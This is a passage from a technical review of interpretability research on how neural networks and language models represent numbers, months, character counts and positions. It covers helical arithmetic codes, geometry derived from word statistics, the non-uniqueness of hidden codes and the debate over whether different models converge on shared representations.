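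In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded, by contrast, that four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. They replaced the activity of single neurons with their activity in another arithmetic problem and measured how the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to account for most of the correct answers. The group then plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem. One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of those results. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to simple rules of this kind.

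The two descriptions are more compatible than they sound. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 8 follows a narrow rule, but its activity also has a period of 10. If a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is active too, the answer must be 158, 168 or 178, and a neuron with another range can distinguish between them. Studying neurons one by one cannot show whether those with the same period jointly represent an angle.

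In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B whose silencing cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Silencing all the other neurons in that part of the layer cut it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron's output is an arrow in the plane for that period, and the arrows add up to one that points to the correct remainder. So each neuron may look like a separate heuristic even though the group computes an angle. This supports the helical description for one layer of one model, and the researchers caution that other models may differ.

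### A circle of months that addition bypasses

Language models also arrange the months in a circle. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. Given how small networks perform modular addition, we might have expected it to move six places round the circle instead.

They showed this by copying activity between prompts. Activity from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with February. Activity from the question about August made it complete an unrelated addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114. The sums 9 and 21 remained distinct at this stage, although both correspond to September. Where the model performs the addition, the sum was present by layer 18, but probes could not reliably find the circle of months until layers 22 to 25. Even for questions the model answered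 wrongly, 63 per cent of the interventions revealed the correct sum, so the model often failed only when converting the sum to a month.

A normative explanation that the circle exists to add months would therefore have been wrong about this model. The circle may still help with the conversion, which Feucht's group did not analyse, or with other tasks.

### Geometry from word statistics

The circle of months also appears in models too simple to answer such questions. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, which give each word a list of numbers based only on which words occur near it. For two words *i* and *j*, the relevant statistic is approximately

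*M(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]*

where *P(i, j)* is the probability that they occur close together, and *P(i)* and *P(j)* are their overall frequencies. *M* is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would predict. The main directions of the embeddings are the eigenvectors of *M* with the largest eigenvalues.

In English text, how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, so the eigenvectors of their co-occurrence matrix are waves around the year. If the association between two months falls by a factor of *e* for every three months that separate them, the wave that repeats once a year is the strongest. The wave that repeats twice has 34 per cent as much variance, and the one that repeats three times has 18 per cent. A plot of the two main directions shows a circle, and the faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. Historical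 years don't wrap round, so they form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues derived these shapes mathematically and found close matches in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

The place-cell target played the same role in the grid-cell models that *M* plays here. In both cases the waves come from what the network has to reproduce, so they are weak evidence for the computation researchers had in mind.

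Karkada's group suggests that a similar argument might apply to grid cells, if the brain learns to predict an animal's next position. But when association simply fades with distance, as it does for months, the slowest waves are the strongest. The same was true for plain Gaussian place-cell targets. The argument would therefore need a further assumption to produce hexagons with a fixed spacing.

The statistical explanation is also a kind of optimality result, because word embeddings are optimized to capture which words occur together, and the circle is a good way to do that. So the disagreement is mostly about whether the circle is explained by the objective of predicting text in general or by that of doing arithmetic with months. The statistical explanation is harder to apply to character counts. No word means "42 characters since the last line break", so the statistics of word pairs cannot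 directly give the model a curve of counts.

### Changing the data or the task

If word statistics determine a shape, changing them should change the shape even when the training task stays the same. If the shape exists because it is useful for a particular task, it should disappear when training no longer rewards that task, even if the text is otherwise unchanged.

Karkada and colleagues tried the first kind of test by deleting all the statistics on how often months occur near each other. The circle survived in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. This is consistent with their theory because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months. The experiment shows that the circle has many sources in the text. Researchers would probably have to disrupt the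 seasonal pattern of the whole vocabulary to remove it, and they would have to train a language model on the altered text to know whether the same is true of language models.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) varies the statistics of artificial data. Networks learned to compress and reconstruct features whose correlations formed a circle, a figure of eight or a sphere. With two or three hidden dimensions, linear and nonlinear networks arranged the features similarly. With more dimensions, the nonlinear networks arranged them differently, so the correlations alone did not determine the geometry.

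Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, tested number representations more extensively. They trained models on 10 billion tokens of text and examined how the models represented the numbers 0 to 999. They looked for spikes in the strength of waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, and measured how well a linear probe could read a number's last digit, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

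| Model and training text | Spikes | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original text | Yes | 85 |
| Transformer, at most one number per passage | Yes | 45 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between passages | Yes | 29 |
| Transformer, numbers replaced at random with the same overall frequencies | Yes | About 0 |
| Word embeddings (word2vec), original text | Yes | 29 |
| LSTM, original text | Yes | About 0 |

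The spikes require only that some numbers appear more often than others, which probably happens because writers prefer round numbers. A readable last digit also requires informative contexts and a model that can learn from them. The comparison with word2vec uses the same text but changes both the training task and the architecture, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

A simple code shows that a spike can be present when the last digit is not readable. Write a number as *n* = 10*m* + *r*, where *r* is its last digit, and represent it by the single value *r* + *Bm*. The period-10 wave that produces the spike is equally strong for every *B*. If *B* is 0.01, the values for numbers ending in 3 all lie between 3 and 4, where a probe can easily separate them from the rest. If *B* is 10, the value is the number itself, and numbers with other endings lie between 3, 13 and 23. A spike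 therefore doesn't show that the digit is available in a useful form, let alone that the model uses it.

Fu's group also trained transformers on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit chunks, probes could read the last digit almost perfectly, whichever training algorithm the group used. Each chunk of the answer is a remainder after division by 1,000, so the task itself requires modular addition. When every number fitted into one chunk, the representations varied with the random seed and the training algorithm, and probes stayed near chance. In base 15, the readable remainders were those after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. Word statistics cannot explain these results, because the training data contained no ordinary text. Similar waves can thus come from general text in one model and from arithmetic in another, so their source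 cannot be identified from their shape.

Researchers could train one model on text wrapped at fixed widths and another on the same words with line breaks in random places. The character count would help the first model predict line breaks, but not the second. If the second model still developed the curve that represents this count, the demands of line-breaking would not be needed to explain it. Gurnee's group studied an already trained model and did not run this comparison.

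### Training the geometry directly

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on the geometry during training. They found a helix for character counts in Llama-3.1-8B too, and removing its three main directions sharply increased the model's line-breaking errors. They then fine-tuned the model without scoring its answers, using a loss that mainly measured how far the average activity for each value lay from its place on an ideal circle or helix.

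This worked surprisingly well. On questions about months up to 95 months ahead, accuracy rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers (71.9 per cent). In line-breaking, the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning tidied the model's circles and helices, but its other changes did more to reduce the model's mistakes. Todd and colleagues tested the effect of the tidier shapes by copying the fine-tuned model's activity into the original model, but only within the circles or helix they had trained. Accuracy on months rose by just one percentage point, and the error in line-breaking fell only to 12.9 characters. For months, copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement.

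The model needs its helix to break lines correctly, but the match between its helix and an ideal one is a poor predictor of its performance. An ideal helix explained 69 per cent of the variance in the original model's character counts, 73 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 93 per cent after training on the geometry, yet ordinary fine-tuning gave the smallest errors.

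## How far good performance fixes a representation: theorems and tests

In the line-breaking experiment, the model with the tidiest helix did not make the smallest errors. At the end of their 2022 paper on grid cells, Schaeffer and colleagues give a general reason why geometry and performance don't always match. Many objectives can have the same best code, so we can't infer what a brain optimises from the code we find in it. We also can't predict which code a network will use from its objective alone, because many codes can be equally good for that objective. In their sweep, for example, networks could path-integrate with or without grid-like units.

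They expect some features of a code to be easier to predict than others. Any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs needs some representation of round red objects, but it can spread that representation over its units in countless ways. We can therefore ask separately whether two networks share:

- encoded information, meaning that we can recover the same variables from both
- population geometry, meaning that the distances between activity patterns are the same
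- single-unit tuning, meaning that individual units respond to the same things.

Networks whose units match one to one also have the same geometry, and networks with the same geometry encode the same information, but neither implication holds in reverse.

### Inserting a matrix and its inverse

A linear network with two layers of weights multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W₁* to get the activity of its hidden units, then multiplies that activity by *W₂* to get its output:

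*y = W₂ W₁ x*

For any invertible matrix *Q*, we can replace *W₁* with *QW₁* and *W₂* with *W₂Q⁻¹*. The hidden activity changes from *W₁x* to *QW₁x*, but the output stays the same for every input because *Q⁻¹* undoes *Q*.

Suppose a network with two hidden units only has to report an animal's position, *e* metres east and *n* metres north of the centre of a square room. Here are three of its possible codes:

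| Code | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Change in activity, 1 m east | Change in activity, 1 m north | Error from noisy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | *e* | *n* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated | (*e* + *n*)/√2 | (*n* − *e*)/√2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretched | 10*e* | *n*/10 | 10 | 0.1 | 50 |

All three codes carry the same information and give the same output. Rotating the code changes what each unit responds to but keeps all the distances. Stretching it changes the distances, so that a metre east is a hundred times as far as a metre north when measured in the code. The last column gives the squared error, relative to that of the plain code, caused by adding a little random noise to every weight.

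### Which demands remove the freedom

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived all the weights that reach the lowest possible error in networks of this kind, provided the hidden layer is not a bottleneck. They found that the hidden code can be almost anything. In one task the network had to learn where items belong in a hierarchy, and some of the optimal weights arrange the items' hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant.

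Testing such a network on new data doesn't distinguish between the codes in the table. The network's answers depend only on the product *W₂W₁*, so all the codes generalise equally well. Noise in the input also affects their answers equally, because it passes through the same product.

Noise in the weights does make a difference, because it enters each layer separately. In the stretched code, the output layer has to multiply unit 2 by 10, which also multiplies any error that noisy input weights cause in that unit. Unit 1 is so active that even a small error in its output weight noticeably changes the output. Braun and colleagues prove that the codes most robust to weight noise all have the same geometry, and that the training data fully determine it. These codes can still differ by a rotation, so their shared geometry does not determine the tuning of single units.

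Keeping the weights small has a similar effect. The plain and rotated codes have the smallest possible weights and are also the most robust to weight noise, so the two objectives have the same solutions here. If we found the plain code in a network, we couldn't tell whether training had penalised large weights or added noise to the weights.

The two objectives favour the same geometry only because the animal's position varies equally in both directions. In a room four times as long as it is wide, a penalty on large weights favours a hidden map with the same proportions as the room, while robustness to weight noise favours a map only twice as long as it is wide. Adding an objective can therefore fix the geometry, but the result can depend on which objective is added.

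Networks with rectified units have less freedom, since most rotations would produce negative activities, but they still have a lot. Braun's group trained a network with 1,024 rectified units to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still classified every training image as before.

The researchers also added units whose output weights were zero, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Such a unit could have any map, even a perfect hexagonal one, without contributing to the output. As in the linear case, the enlarged networks were more sensitive to weight noise than the originals.

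These results show which codes are possible, but not which of them training produces. When Braun's group trained the digit network from small random weights, the network developed a code that reflected the task. The theorems imply that such a code is due to the inductive bias of training as well as to the task.

They give another reason to be careful when comparing models with brains. In the group's simulations, how well one network's hidden activity predicted another's depended mainly on how constrained each code was, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function.

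### What a competent agent must know

A different kind of theorem assumes competence at many goals instead of accuracy on one task. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can estimate its environment's transition probabilities, meaning the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. They call such an estimate a world model.

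The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities don't change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions deterministically. It must also be able to pursue goals that consist of up to *n* steps in sequence, and to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If *P* is a true transition probability and *P̂* the estimate, then

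*|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))*

If *P* = 0.7 and an agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best one, the error is at most 0.23 when *n* is 10 and at most 0.07 when *n* is 100.

The method infers a probability from a series of choices that work like bets. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door with probability 0.7. We ask the agent to press it ten times and to choose between two goals, that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65 per cent chance of success. When *r* is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62 per cent chance. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" as *r* goes from 6 to 7, and from this we can infer that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses, the range would narrow to between 0.694 and 0.704. An imperfect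 agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on immediate goals gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted model's average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, and requires competence at a narrower set of goals.

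These theorems are about what information an agent encodes. The method uses only the agent's choices, so it would extract the same world model from any two agents that behave identically. We could insert a matrix and its inverse into a linear part of the agent's network, or replace the whole network with an enormous table of actions, and get the same result. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. A rat that met the theorem's conditions would have to know where its steps lead, but it could store this knowledge in grid cells, place cells or any mixture of the two.

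### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A network trained on a single prediction task doesn't meet these conditions, and it may learn less about the world than its accuracy suggests. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in the positions of planets in new solar systems.

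The group then tested what the model had learned by giving it new tasks with little data. If it tracked the masses, relative positions and velocities that determine an orbit in Newtonian mechanics, it should easily learn to predict the force on a planet. They fine-tuned it on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions of the rest were poor.

They also fine-tuned it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. In five samples of solar systems they found five different formulas, all wrong, and three didn't contain the distance between planet and sun. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

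This comparison favours the model that received the masses. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so the transformer could hardly infer the mass from the positions. That may explain some of its errors, but not why distance was missing from most of the formulas. The transformer seems to have learned regularities that let it predict how an orbit continues, much as Kepler could predict orbits from their shape before Newton explained them.

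The group's simplest experiment is close to path integration. Networks read random sequences of steps left, steps right and pauses in a corridor of up to five positions, and learned to predict the next move. Their top predictions were always legal in the longest corridor, but this is a weak test because a pause is always legal.

The researchers then assigned 0 or 1 at random to each position and fine-tuned the networks on a few examples. A network that relies on position should give the same answer after any two sequences that end in the same place. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 and the LSTM 0.78.

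The group also fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board in the game Othello. Some of them often got the board wrong, but the wrong board still allowed the right set of next moves. When the models learned new tasks, they also tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. They seem biased towards the distinctions needed to predict the next move, even though predicting the rest of the game well requires more.

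Vafa's tests measure which variables a model relies on when it learns something new. They don't prove that the other variables are missing, because a model could encode the full board so weakly that fine-tuning on a few examples draws on other variables instead. Still, models that scored higher on the tests also did better on new tasks that depended on the board.

### Strong and weak features

Some variables are much easier to see in a network's activity than others, even when the network computes them all. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to report several features of their inputs. After the networks had learned all the features, their hidden activity still represented some more strongly than others. How strongly a feature was represented depended on how simple it was, how early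 the network learned it, how common it was in the data and where it came in the output.

Two networks can encode the same information and give the same answers, yet appear to have little in common when we compare their geometry. Suppose each network computes two yes-or-no features, *a* and *b*, without error. The first represents them as (3*a*, *b*) and the second as (*a*, 3*b*). If all combinations are equally common, *a* accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in the first network and 10 per cent in the second. Across the six pairs of inputs, the squared distances in the two networks have a correlation of −0.32.

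*Representation biases* (2025) reports that the order of learning explains some but not all of the bias. Training a network on the harder feature first narrows the gap between the two features. Another possible reason is that a nonlinear feature can be represented in many ways, whereas the natural ways to represent a linear one are all equivalent up to a linear map. Whatever the cause, the share of variance a variable accounts for is a poor guide to its importance for the task.

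### The same picture from different networks

How a network arrives at its solution can matter even more. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compared small networks that draw a single image. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs the point's colour, so researchers can plot the activity of every hidden unit as a picture.

Some of the networks had evolved over many generations, as people picked images they found interesting. The group trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same images. The outputs were nearly identical, but the hidden units were very different. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth and leave the rest intact. In the trained networks, similar changes distorted the picture in less meaningful ways.

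Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' codes fractured and entangled. A code is fractured when the network handles what should be one piece of information in several disconnected places, and entangled when functions that should be independent affect one another. They suggest that large models trained by gradient descent may have the same problem.

The experiment is good evidence that output alone doesn't determine how a network is organised inside. It is weaker evidence about large models, because drawing one image places few demands on a network. The evolved networks had ancestors that drew many other images, and this history may have favoured parts that are easy to reuse. If so, training on a wider range of tasks might make trained networks more orderly too.

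### The case for convergence

There is also evidence that networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and with different objectives converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models, though trained only on text, also had representations more similar to those of vision models.

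The group measured similarity by comparing neighbours. For each of 1,024 images with captions, the researchers found the *k* = 10 images that a vision model represents most similarly and the 10 captions that a language model represents most similarly. The score is the average overlap:

*score = average over i of |N_vision(i) ∩ N_language(i)| / k*

Here *N(i)* is the set of neighbours of item *i*. The highest score between language and vision models was about 0.16, so on average the models shared fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours. Random neighbours would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement with some noise or reflects large remaining differences.

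Convergence has three proposed causes. The first is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, which is a version of the argument that hard tasks leave few solutions. The second is that larger models are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and the third is that deep networks tend towards simple solutions. Only the first cause comes from the tasks, while the other two depend on the networks and how they learn.

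Huh's group also derived what the shared representation might look like. For certain learning methods, the ideal dot product between two representations is, apart from a constant, the co-occurrence statistic that explained the circle of months in word embeddings. If images and texts were one-to-one views of the same events, the statistic would be the same for both, and so would the ideal geometry. The group acknowledges that they aren't, since a photograph can't easily express a belief in freedom of speech. Dot products also don't change when the code rotates, so this theory doesn't determine how single units respond.

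### How much of the geometry is shared

Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that common measures of overall geometry give higher scores to wider networks even when the activity is random. With many units and few inputs, some units in one network will resemble units in the other by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, which gives deeper networks more chances to score well.

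To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues paired the inputs at random many times, repeated the whole analysis and found the score τ that chance rarely exceeds. They then rescaled the real score *s* to (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if it was below τ. For example, if *s* is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the corrected score is 0.17.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 on the overlap of neighbours. The distances to those neighbours differed between models, so they concluded that networks converge only on which items are close to one another. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that performance is linked to similarity only on the neighbour measure.

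Even the agreement on neighbours turned out to be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 15 million items instead of 1,024, and the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In the smaller set, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be almost any other car. With millions of items, a vision model can match it to a car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car.

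The overlap between vision and language models stayed stable when the group compared the nearest 1 per cent of all items instead of the ten nearest items. The models therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Among recent language models, better results on reasoning tests no longer come with a closer match to vision models.

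Models of the same kind share much more geometry. For example, six language models given the same image captions ordered the images within each category almost identically. But such models learn from overlapping text and often have similar architectures, so we can't attribute this similarity to good performance alone.

### Shared information and shared units

Huh and colleagues also cite experiments that test for shared information more directly. Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a single trained linear layer with an added constant. If the combined network works well, the later layers can use the information the early ones provide. Researchers have successfully stitched together vision models trained on different sets of images and connected a vision model to a language model in a similar way.

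Passing this test is weak evidence that two codes share a geometry, because the connecting layer can undo any linear change to the code. The plain and stretched position codes, for example, would be interchangeable. Stitching and the comparison of neighbours can therefore give different results for the same two networks without contradicting each other.

There is also some evidence that networks share tuning. Many vision networks, like early visual areas in the brain, have units that respond to edges at particular angles. Huh and colleagues also describe "Rosetta Neurons", individual units that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. Such matches would be surprising if networks could rotate their codes freely, so something must favour particular axes. Rectified units could be one reason. But finding some units that match doesn't show that the rest do, and Schaeffer's group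 expects complete agreement only where the task outweighs everything else that shapes the code.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by listing all the similarity tests they pass, which is more informative than giving a single score. The list still doesn't establish what the shared activity represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance cannot settle that question.

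Suppose two networks learn from recordings of an animal that always runs along a track at the same speed. Their activity could match perfectly, and we still might not know whether it encodes distance or time, because distance and time increase together in every recording. We could find out by changing the animal's speed.
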